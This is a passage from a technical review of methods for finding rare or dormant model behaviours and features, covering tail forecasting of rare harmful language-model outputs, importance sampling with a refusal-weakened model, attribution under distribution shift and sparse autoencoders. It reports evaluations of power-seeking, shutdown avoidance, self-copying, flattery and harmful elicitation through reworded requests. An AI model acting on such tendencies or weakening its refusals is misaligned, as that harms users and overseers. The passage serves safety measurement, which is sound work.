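Talento and colleagues applied the method to 14 newborns, eight of whom had seizures, and used the results to sort the infants into two groups. The best version matched the experts' diagnoses for all 14. The same procedure with ordinary canonical correlation, which uses all the data, stayed below 80 per cent accuracy. But the researchers used the diagnoses to pick the best version from 75 combinations of frequency band, pair of regions and clustering setting. With so few infants, it may be less accurate on new ones.

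The method could in principle take a layer's activations as one group and the model's outputs as the other, and return a direction in the activations without anyone having to propose a feature first. Layer size is an obstacle, because the estimated matrix for a layer with 4,000 activations cannot be inverted unless at least 4,000 inputs pass the threshold. If 1 per cent of inputs pass, that requires at least 400,000 inputs, and considerably more for stable estimates.

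### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Researchers have made more progress applying extreme-value statistics to models' outputs than to their features. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on most attempts and a harmful answer on a few. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* defines the *elicitation probability* p of a query as the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. Even if a test produces no harmful answers, its queries will differ in elicitation probability, and the pattern of these differences contains information about larger samples of queries.

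The method first converts each probability to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which has no upper limit, whereas p cannot exceed 1. For many distributions, the largest values in big samples follow a Gumbel distribution. If the scores do, then for high x

log P(ψ > x) ≈ ax + b

where a is negative. The score that one query in n exceeds comes from setting the probability to 1/n:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The researchers estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Converting back to probabilities gives

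−log p = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. In powers of ten, −log p has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The next values are 2.7 and 1.8, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should produce the behaviour about 1.7 per cent of the time.

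The straight line is an assumption, because extreme-value theory allows two other families of distribution besides the Gumbel. The researchers prefer the Gumbel partly by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, so the case for the method depends on how well it does in tests.

In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics, all designed to draw out a particular piece of information. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast three quantities for four Claude models from 2024: the highest elicitation probability among all the queries in a deployment, the share of queries above a given probability, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table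 gives the average error in powers of ten, so 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Fitting the tail separately clearly helped, especially for the share of dangerous queries, but an average error of 1.7 is still a factor of 50. The researchers report that 72 per cent of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The tail method underestimated the highest probability 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the normal distribution, so its errors were more often overestimates, which are safer.

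Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but ignores other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in them. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.17 powers of ten. This error is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because these forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries and the researchers left out any topic where one of 100 trial queries drew out the information at least half the time.

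The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere, with 100,000 different sets of background instructions. Its average error in estimating the highest probability of a bad choice was 0.05, compared with 0.12 when assuming a normal distribution. When the researchers combined the results of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

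Another test was whether the forecasts could predict which of two models would find the more dangerous query for the same money, a cheap one that could write many queries or an expensive one that could write fewer. The forecasts were right 63 per cent of the time, not much better than the 54 per cent from always picking the model that won more often. When the results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

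### Measuring the risk of a single query

The forecasts need elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure when harmful answers are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* addresses this problem. It first shows how much harmful behaviour a test can miss by sampling only one answer per request. The experiment gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round their safeguards. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

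| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter at this scale. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report a harmful answer to 63 per cent of requests even if the tested model never gave one. Olmo's figure is low, so the judge was probably more reliable than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the rarest cases may still be errors.

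To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, the researchers used *importance sampling*. They drew answers x from an unsafe version of the model, q, and corrected for how much likelier each answer was under q than under the original model, p. With h(x) equal to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

(1/k) Σ h(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Suppose harmful answers have a probability of one in 10,000 under the original model and one in ten under the unsafe one, and that the correction is the same for all of them. Among 500 answers from the unsafe model, about 50 are harmful. Each counts as 1/1,000 of an answer, so the estimate is 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000, which is correct. If the 500 answers came from the original model instead, there would be a 95 per cent chance that none were harmful.

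The unsafe version has to produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original, or a few answers with huge corrections will dominate the estimate. To make it, the researchers found the direction in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and partly removed it, which makes the model refuse less. They could also mix in the original model's word probabilities, or have the original model take over after the first few words of the answer. They tuned these settings on a tenth of the requests.

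Estimates from 1,000 answers generally agreed with those from 10,000 answers by the original model. The method also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts, using about a twentieth of the usual number of samples. But 10,000 answers are too few to confirm very small probabilities, because an event with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear in them. Some estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and these depend entirely on the method. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering.

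### When the queries change

The result most relevant to distribution shift came from rewording the requests. Another model, Grok-3, wrote 25 versions of each of 309 requests, keeping the meaning roughly the same and using no tricks. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent in the worst version. The researchers confirmed that wording mattered by directly sampling 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 per cent of the originals and 61 per cent of the worst rewrites.

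Such estimates can also predict risk on new queries from the same source. If F(t) is the share of queries whose probability of harm is at most t, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is

1 − F(t)^n

The researchers estimated F from 30 per cent of the rewrites and predicted the results for the other 70 per cent well. But they split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups, which makes prediction easier. This formula also gives a risk of zero if no test query exceeds t, however many new queries arrive. The Gumbel line can forecast probabilities higher than any in the test, but this requires assuming that the tail has a particular shape.

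Both approaches assume that the new queries come from the same distribution as the old ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* studies changes in the number of queries but not in their source, and notes that attackers may adapt to the model. A query's probability of harm does not depend on how common the query is. If familiar queries become more or less frequent, an analyst who knows the new frequencies can therefore recalculate the total risk, but queries of a kind that nobody tested remain a problem.

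Neither method identifies the feature responsible. Importance sampling gives the right probability even if the direction used to make the unsafe model is unrelated to the original model's harmful answers. But an analyst could use the per-query estimates to search for causes, by taking each query's probability of harm as the output score S, finding the features with high tail scores, and checking by ablation whether they affect the answers. Two wordings of the same request that carry very different risks would be especially useful, because the model should represent them in mostly the same way.

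## Do attribution methods reveal a feature before it becomes decisive?

An attribution score describes a model's behaviour on the inputs an analyst chooses. If those inputs resemble the training data, a dormant feature often cannot affect the score. To test unfamiliar inputs, the analyst needs some idea of which ones to try. Several methods avoid this difficulty, but only by using data from after the shift.

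### Scores on familiar data

The gradient reveals the rare feature b in the logit a + 10b even on inputs that lack it, but only because that model is linear. A deep network could compute b's contribution as

20·max(0, b − 0.5)

This still equals 10 when b = 1, but its slope at b = 0 is zero, so the gradient score is zero on every input that lacks the feature. Shapley and ablation scores also miss b if b never appears in the sample.

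*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tests how attribution changes as a shortcut becomes more common. The researchers linked a small patch to dogs in the training images, varied how many images contained it, and then added the patch to test pictures of ships. The more common the patch had been in training, the more of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. The method therefore tracked the shortcut, but only on test images to which the researchers had added the patch.

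When features are redundant, an analyst can learn more from ablation by measuring how far the logit moves than by counting changed decisions. For the logit 2a + 3b, this gives a score of 2 for a and 3 for b. The method works less well in a network that compensates for missing parts. The analyst may then need to remove several features together, and testing every pair of 1,000 features would take 499,500 ablations.

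A suppressed feature is hardest to find when the network computes it and its counterpart from a single input. In the logit r + 5h − 5s, changing that input changes h and s equally, so their effects cancel and every attribution score for the input is zero. To detect the feature, the analyst would have to change one term inside the network while holding the other fixed.

### Familiar and unfamiliar combinations

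Formulas show where the interventional and observational Shapley scores part ways. Let v(T) be the model's average output when only the features in the set T are known. For the interventional score,

v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

For the observational score, also called the *conditional* score,

v(T) = E[f(X) | X_T = x_T]

With two features, the Shapley score of a is

φ_a = ½[v(a) − v(∅)] + ½[v(a, b) − v(b)]

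For the redundant model at an input where a = b = 1, the interventional v(a) is the average of the logits for b = 1 and b = −1, which are 5 and −1, so it equals 2. The second logit comes from a = 1 with b = −1, a combination that never occurs in training and that exposes b's larger weight. The conditional v(a) is 5, because every training case with a = 1 also has b = 1.

Unfamiliar combinations can also produce misleading scores. Suppose a hospital model uses the logit

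r + 20ns

where r = ±1 is independent of the other features, n is 1 for newborn babies, and s is 1 for smokers. A tenth of the patients are newborns and a fifth are smokers, but nobody is both. The last term is zero for every patient, so training has no reason to correct its coefficient. The conditional scores of n and s are always zero. The interventional calculation, however, pairs smokers with newborns, which gives each smoker a score of 1 for smoking and −1 for not being a newborn. Across all patients, n and s have a mean absolute score of 0.4, compared with 1 for r.

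Ablation can have the same problem. Replacing n with zero changes nothing, but replacing it with its mean of 0.1 adds 2 to every smoker's logit and changes the decision for the half with r = −1.

Whether such a score is an artefact depends on which changes are possible. No newborn smokes, but a software fault could start recording some as smokers, much as swapped codes affected the hospital model that Lundberg and colleagues studied. The interventional score would then have been a useful warning. An analyst who finds a high interventional score and a low conditional one should therefore check whether any of the combinations responsible could occur.

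This is harder with images. A waterbird can appear on land, but the classifier's inputs are pixels, and drawing pixels independently produces noise instead of a bird on a different background. Someone has to define the bird and the background as separate features before a Shapley calculation can recombine them.

### Planted shortcuts and three kinds of explanation

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user does not already suspect. In its motivating example, an engineer receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

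They trained image classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. In the training images for one class, they planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the same signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If the model now assigned more than 85 per cent of these to the marked class, they called it spurious. They called a model normal if the figure was below 10 per cent for every signal and class.

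The researchers tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution marks the pixels that matter to a prediction. They used plain gradients and three variants: SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image; integrated gradients, which adds them up along a path from a blank image; and guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network.
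- Concept activation requires the user to supply images of a concept, such as a hospital tag. The method they used, TCAV, trains a linear classifier to find the direction in the activations that represents the concept, then measures how sensitive the model's output is to that direction.
- Training-point ranking estimates how much each training image affected the model's error on a test image.

They compared attribution maps using an index of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high. The table gives results for the bone-age task. A high number is good in the top row and bad in the other two.

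| Maps compared | Tag, plain gradient | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, plain gradient | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on a marked image, and an ideal map of the signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Spurious and normal models on an unmarked image | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Spurious and normal models on a marked image | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

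The maps usually located the tag when it was in the image, but not the blur. The middle row represents an engineer who has only unmarked images, so the planted signal is like a rare feature that never appears in the sample. Guided backpropagation produced similar-looking maps for spurious and normal models.

The plain-gradient result is harder to interpret. The two models' maps were quite different, with a similarity of 0.37, yet Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure to reveal the shortcut. That is reasonable from the point of view of an engineer, who has no normal model for comparison and could not identify the tag from a different map. But maps from two normal models might also differ, and without comparing them it is unclear how much of the difference came from the shortcut.

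The maps also gave false alarms. On marked dog pictures, the plain-gradient maps from normal models had a similarity of 0.76 to an ideal map of the tag, compared with 0.71 for models that relied on it. Anyone who trusted these maps would have concluded that both kinds of model relied on the tag.

TCAV did not have this problem. When the researchers tested for the spurious features, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results for spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. They also tried a method that proposes its own concepts by dividing images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

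Training-point ranking also depended on the test image. For an image with the planted signal, a spurious model's most influential training images tended to contain the signal too. But these images all belonged to the same class, which raised the share of influential images from the test image's own class, a common measure of explanation quality. A user who relied on that measure might have trusted the spurious model more.

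The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warned about possible signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
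| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV results rejected the spurious model. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating among people who had not been warned, but only to the neutral midpoint of the scale.

Dormant features are probably harder to find than these shortcuts. The researchers chose spurious models that relied strongly on the planted signal, and a user with ordinary training images would have seen that signal in one of the classes.

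### Information that people do not notice

An explanation can contain traces of a shortcut that users fail to spot. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the user with a second classifier that received an explanation and predicted whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. The explainer's score is this classifier's accuracy, with 50 per cent being chance.

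They used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes and planted a square, a stripe or noise across the whole image. For each signal they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They trained the second classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. The table shows its accuracy for the noise signal, including on the hardest images, which came from unmarked classes and contained no noise.

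| Explanation | dSprites, all images | dSprites, hardest images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Influential training images | 79.5% | 70.7% | 70.3% | 64.5% |
| Extracted concepts | 74.4% | 65.2% | 56.9% | 56.6% |

Attribution maps of clean 3dshapes images were enough to identify spurious models almost perfectly, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps that a person could use. Training on marked images, through the shortcut or something else, had affected how the models processed unrelated pictures.

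Cardozo and colleagues also showed a weakness in the earlier measures by testing an artificial explainer that produced random noise. On Adebayo and colleagues' measure for a known signal, the random maps scored 0.965, close to the ideal maps' score of 1. The difference was much clearer with the second classifier, which scored 51 per cent with the random maps and 82 per cent with the ideal ones.

The two studies are compatible because the second classifier learned from 140 models, half of them with the same planted signal as the test models, while Adebayo's engineer has one model and no examples. A developer could train such a classifier to detect a known kind of shortcut. To find unknown shortcuts, it would have to work on new kinds of signal. Researchers could test this by training it on models that rely on squares and stripes, then giving it models that rely on noise.

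### Newer searches for shortcuts

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tests a related use of attribution, though it does not repeat Adebayo and colleagues' experiment. It examines SpRAy, which groups the attribution maps of many images so that separate groups may reveal separate strategies used by the model. SpRAy doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut in advance, but it performed poorly with complex features and with data in which very few images contradicted the shortcut. It may therefore fail when a core feature and a shortcut almost always agree, which is also when ordinary accuracy tests are least likely to reveal the problem.

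Most attribution checks for shortcuts look at one image at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes a test over a whole dataset. It divides each image into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses permutation tests to compare the rankings from three models. This could help show whether attribution maps differ by more than chance would produce. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) studies false alarms by adding a feature that correlates with the model's output and measuring whether the explanation wrongly credits it.

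For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) combines a search for suspicious cues with counterfactual editing. Before editing, it looks for training examples that contain a cue but don't have the cue's usual label. If the model predicts that usual label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue, the method flags the cue as suspicious. This test for partial shortcuts takes little compute, but it can't be used when two features always agree in training, because there are no contradictory examples.

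### Comparing attributions after the data change

Once new data arrive, an analyst can use the method of Mougan and colleagues, which trains a second classifier, the detector, to distinguish the model's Shapley scores on new data from those on old data. They measure the detector's success by its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a random new case above a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. If the detector is linear, its coefficients also indicate which features' scores have changed.

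Their method detected a new correlation of 0.2, which tests of each variable missed, because a correlation can change the average Shapley score. If a model multiplies two variables with mean 0 and variance 1, each variable's Shapley score is half the product, x₁x₂/2. The average score is zero when the variables are independent and 0.1 when their correlation is 0.2.

A linear detector can still miss the redundant case, where the interventional scores are 2a and 3b. If a and b begin to disagree but each remains +1 half the time, both scores still average zero and the detector has an AUC of 0.5. A decision tree could detect the change by learning that scores of 2 and −3 never appeared together before the shift.

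Mougan Navarro (2025) extended the tests in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*. In one test, two variables gradually became more correlated. In another, the new data contained a growing share of people from a group absent from the training data. The table shows how closely several indicators tracked the size of each shift, where 1 is the best possible score.

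| Indicator | Growing correlation | Growing share of a new group |
|---|---|---|
| Detector using attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Detector using predictions | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Distance between old and new predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Detector using inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Tests of each input separately | 0.01 | 0.99 |

(The figures for the new group are for a model built from decision trees.)

Attributions were far better than inputs for detecting the changed correlation, but only slightly better than predictions. For the new group, simple tests of the inputs did just as well as attributions. Attributions have the clearest advantage over predictions when changes in the inputs cancel out in the model's output. Suppose a model adds two variables, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. If the variables exchange ranges, the distribution of predictions stays the same, but the attributions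 for both variables change.

Mougan Navarro trained an income model on 2014 US census data from California and compared its attributions with those for 2018 data from California, other states and Puerto Rico. The attributions differed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where the difference came mainly from place of birth. For a model of commuting times, the largest difference was in Puerto Rico in the earlier paper but in Kansas in the thesis, so the exact rankings are somewhat uncertain.

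The thesis gives an example of the concept shift that the method cannot detect. Suppose the label is 2x₁ + 5x₂ in the old data and 5x₁ + 2x₂ in the new data, and both variables are independent and standard normal throughout. The distribution of inputs doesn't change, so the distributions of the model's predictions and attributions don't change either. But its mean squared error rises from 0 to 18. An analyst who has new labels can detect the change by training a second model on them and comparing the two models' attributions.

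### Attributing a loss of accuracy

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, use labels from both the old and the new data to find the features behind a concept shift. Their method, SGShift, keeps the old model's output h(x) fixed and learns a correction:

h(x) + δ₁x₁ + … + δ_p x_p

It chooses the δs to minimise the prediction error on the new data plus a penalty:

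λ(|δ₁| + … + |δ_p|)

The penalty sets many of the δs to zero, and the features that remain are the method's explanation of the shift.

The redundant model shows why this cannot work in advance. Suppose the label follows a, and the correction 3a − 3b is added to the faulty logit 2a + 3b. The result is 5a, which always has the right sign. In training, however, a and b are equal, so the correction is always zero and the penalty favours leaving it out. Only new labelled cases in which a and b disagree provide evidence that the correction is needed.

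A version called SGShift-K adds a synthetic copy of each feature, known as a *knockoff*. The copies preserve the correlations among the original features but have no further relation to the label. A real feature counts as a discovery only if it does better than its copy, which limits false alarms.

Lyu and colleagues tested the methods on three hospital datasets. They generated artificial labels and changed how randomly chosen features related to the label in the new data, so they knew which features had changed. The table shows the probability that a method ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one when the model being explained was of a different type from the one that generated the labels.

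| Data | Difference in Shapley scores | SGShift | SGShift-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes readmissions | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| COVID-19 hospital admissions | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Hospital costs | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The Shapley comparison used separate models trained on the old and new data, so it also used labels from both. On the hospital-cost data, SGShift-K found more than half of the changed features with 100 new cases and more than 85 per cent with 500, with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. A developer could therefore diagnose some shifts soon after they begin if labels arrive quickly.

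Lyu and colleagues also applied the method to real shifts. For COVID-19 admissions before and after the Omicron variant, the highest-ranked feature was respiratory failure, whose association with admission had weakened. This fits clinical evidence that Omicron caused less severe lung disease. In American income data, they found 87 cases in which a model from one state did worse in another. In every case, a correction using fewer than half of the features recovered 90 per cent of the lost performance, and in many cases fewer than 5 per cent were enough. These results suggest that an analyst may often need to investigate only a few features once a shift has begun. However, a small correction does not prove that few causal relations changed, and Lyu and colleagues do not present the selected features as causes.

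### Faithfulness scores on unfamiliar data

An analyst who uses attributions to diagnose a shift also needs to know whether they remain faithful on the new data. Researchers often test this by deleting parts of the input. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the model's confidence in its prediction falls after they remove the words with the highest attribution scores. *Sufficiency* measures how much of that confidence remains when they keep only those words.

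Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, found that both scores often rose on unfamiliar data, although they had expected a fall. For example, they fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive and tested it on two collections of film reviews, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and IMDB. The table gives comprehensiveness for DeepLift, an attribution method that compares each neuron's activation with a reference value, and for words chosen at random.

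| Test data | DeepLift | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| SST | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| IMDB | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

DeepLift seemed more faithful on the film reviews, but its advantage over random words did not change. The model's predictions were probably less stable on unfamiliar text, so deleting almost any words affected them more. In one test on Amazon reviews, random words scored 0.27 and DeepLift scored 0.25. Of the five methods, only the one that multiplies a word's attention weight by its gradient beat random words in every comparison. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend reporting a random baseline and trusting a method only if it does better.

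The same caution applies to methods designed for shifting data. In *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020) trained a second network to estimate the main model's error, then scored each feature by how much the estimated error rose when they masked it. They tested the method on artificial data after changing its correlations or variances, and measured success by how much the prediction changed when they masked the top-scoring quarter of features. A large change is convincing only if masking random features has a much smaller effect. The second network also learns from old labels, so if a concept shift changes the right answers but not the inputs, the feature scores stay the same.

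## Do sparse autoencoders reveal such features?

Someone usually has to define a feature, such as a background or a tone of voice, before an attribution method can score it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces candidate features without anyone proposing them, by rewriting a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary.

### A list to read through

To interpret an SAE latent, an analyst runs the model on a large collection of text and reads the passages that activate the latent most. This works as well for rare latents as for common ones if the collection contains some passages that activate them. For example, if the dictionary has a latent for b in the logit a + 10b, its top passages will all contain b, even though b appears in only one input in 10,000.

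An SAE can also help with suppressed features, such as h in the logit r + 5h − 5s. If h and s have separate latents, an analyst can set the one for h to zero without changing the one for s, even if the network computes both from the same input.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) gives an example of a sparse autoencoder revealing a pattern that researchers didn't have to suspect in advance. In a dataset of passages written either by people or by ChatGPT, one latent separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT passages were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space.

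The SAE turned out to be unnecessary, though. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the same activations, applied it to 2.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of other text, and found that it too responded most to punctuation. They think SAEs might still help when a dataset contains several shortcuts, because an SAE could separate them, while a regression combines them into one score.

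### What training can leave out

An SAE can only list directions that it has learned. If x is the model's activation vector, x̂ the SAE's reconstruction and f_i the activation of latent i, a common training objective is to minimise the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most latents at zero. If a direction is present with probability p and has length m when present, leaving it out of the dictionary adds roughly pm² to the average error. Omitting a direction present in one input in 10,000 therefore adds a thousandth as much error as omitting an equally long one present in one input in ten, so a dictionary of limited size will tend to include the common one rather than the rare one. The objective doesn't measure how strongly later layers respond to a direction, so b might not get a latent even if it had the largest weight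 in the model.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes this problem for specialist subjects and proposes training separate SAEs for them. The analyst still has to guess which subject to examine, though this is easier than naming a feature.

A larger dictionary has more room for rare directions, but its latents may be less reliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) asked a language model to write new passages resembling those that activated a latent, then checked whether the new passages activated it too. Of 1,347 latents that seemed easy to interpret in an SAE with about a million, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched passages do not explain these failures, because human judges called 79 per cent of the passages that failed "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83 per cent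 of genuine examples.

On average, wider SAEs had less sensitive latents. The researchers excluded any latent for which they found fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, so the test gives no direct evidence about the rarest latents.

Unfamiliar combinations of familiar features cause a different failure. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a small example with three hidden variables. The training data pair the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. SAEs failed to reconstruct this missing combination even when the researchers trained them on the true values of the variables. Sparse coding, which searches for the best few directions separately for each input instead of using one fixed encoder, recovered all three. This matters because redundant features become decisive when they appear in combinations absent from training. But in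 this example the researchers knew the true variables, which nobody knows for a language model.

Some information in the activations does not reach the latents in a usable form. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier trained on a model's representations of photographs had an F1 score of 0.998, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. The best combinations of latents from two types of SAE scored 0.897 and 0.752. The comparison is not entirely fair because the classifier was trained with labels, but the gap is large.

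### Removing a shortcut by hand

The best-known use of SAEs against shortcuts is SHIFT, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They wanted to remove a classifier's reliance on a shortcut without data in which the shortcut and the core feature disagree. They tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The training set contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

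They trained a linear classifier on a language model's activations. They then estimated how much setting each SAE latent to zero would change the classifier's error on the training biographies, and kept the latents with the largest effects. This gave 67 latents for Pythia-70M, a very small model, and 46 for Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters.

A person then looked at the text that activated each latent and judged whether the latent was relevant to profession. For example, a latent that promoted words associated with women was irrelevant. The researchers rejected 55 of the 67 latents for Pythia and 43 of the 46 for Gemma, and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier without those latents on the same biased biographies.

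The table shows the results on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 per cent is ideal.

| Model and method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Pythia, latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
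| Pythia, removed and retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Pythia, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |
| Gemma, original classifier | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemma, latents removed | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemma, removed and retrained | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Gemma, trained on balanced data | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

After retraining, both classifiers did almost as well as ones trained on balanced data. Last-layer retraining achieved something similar for birds and backgrounds, but it needed images in which the bird and background did not match. SHIFT uses human judgement instead of such examples.

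Removing the same number of random latents had almost no effect. Removing neurons was much less effective than removing latents, even when the researchers used the balanced data to choose the neurons, because the neurons that encoded gender also encoded profession. Another method, which uses no SAEs and classifies biographies by their similarity to a set of concepts, reached 67.7 per cent accuracy on the worst group with Pythia and 86.7 per cent with Gemma. SHIFT's advantage over this method was therefore large for Pythia, the smaller model, and modest for Gemma.

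### An easy test

Other researchers repeated the Pythia experiment and argued that Bias in Bios is too simple to show that SHIFT works. Ten of the 55 rejected latents came from the very start of the network, where activations represent individual tokens without their context. Removing only those ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3 per cent, close to the results for all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave a profession accuracy of 84 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 58.5 per cent.

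They also got good results without an SAE. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biased biographies and trained a classifier on an early layer of the model. Its accuracy was 93.7 per cent overall and 89.2 per cent on the worst group, much like SHIFT with retraining. The original experiment therefore mostly shows that an SAE can isolate words like "she". Removing a model's learned tendency to give answers that merely look good to a human would be a much harder test, because that tendency might not show up in any single word.

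*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for comparing SAEs, includes an automated version of SHIFT that covers product reviews as well as biographies. It uses a probe, trained to predict the spurious feature, to choose which latents to remove. It then calculates how much removing them narrows the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and an ideal one. This usefully measures whether an SAE separates two known features, but the probe needs labels for the spurious feature, so the test does not measure whether anyone could discover that feature.

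In *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026) also try to automate the discovery. They study models that classify a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions. Their method has two versions. DIAL receives a list of spurious features, while DIAL+ looks for photographs that the model may have misclassified because of a shortcut, then selects the latents whose removal most often changes the model's answer on them. On the celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for blond hair, DIAL+ raised the worst-group accuracy of the larger of two models from 73.4 to 85.2 per cent. DIAL did better by only 0.09 percentage points, so knowing the shortcut in advance barely helped in this case.

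### Features already in use

SHIFT and DIAL+ both select latents by their effect on the available data. The biased Pythia classifier's answers matched gender far more often than profession, so the gender shortcut was already its main feature and not dormant.

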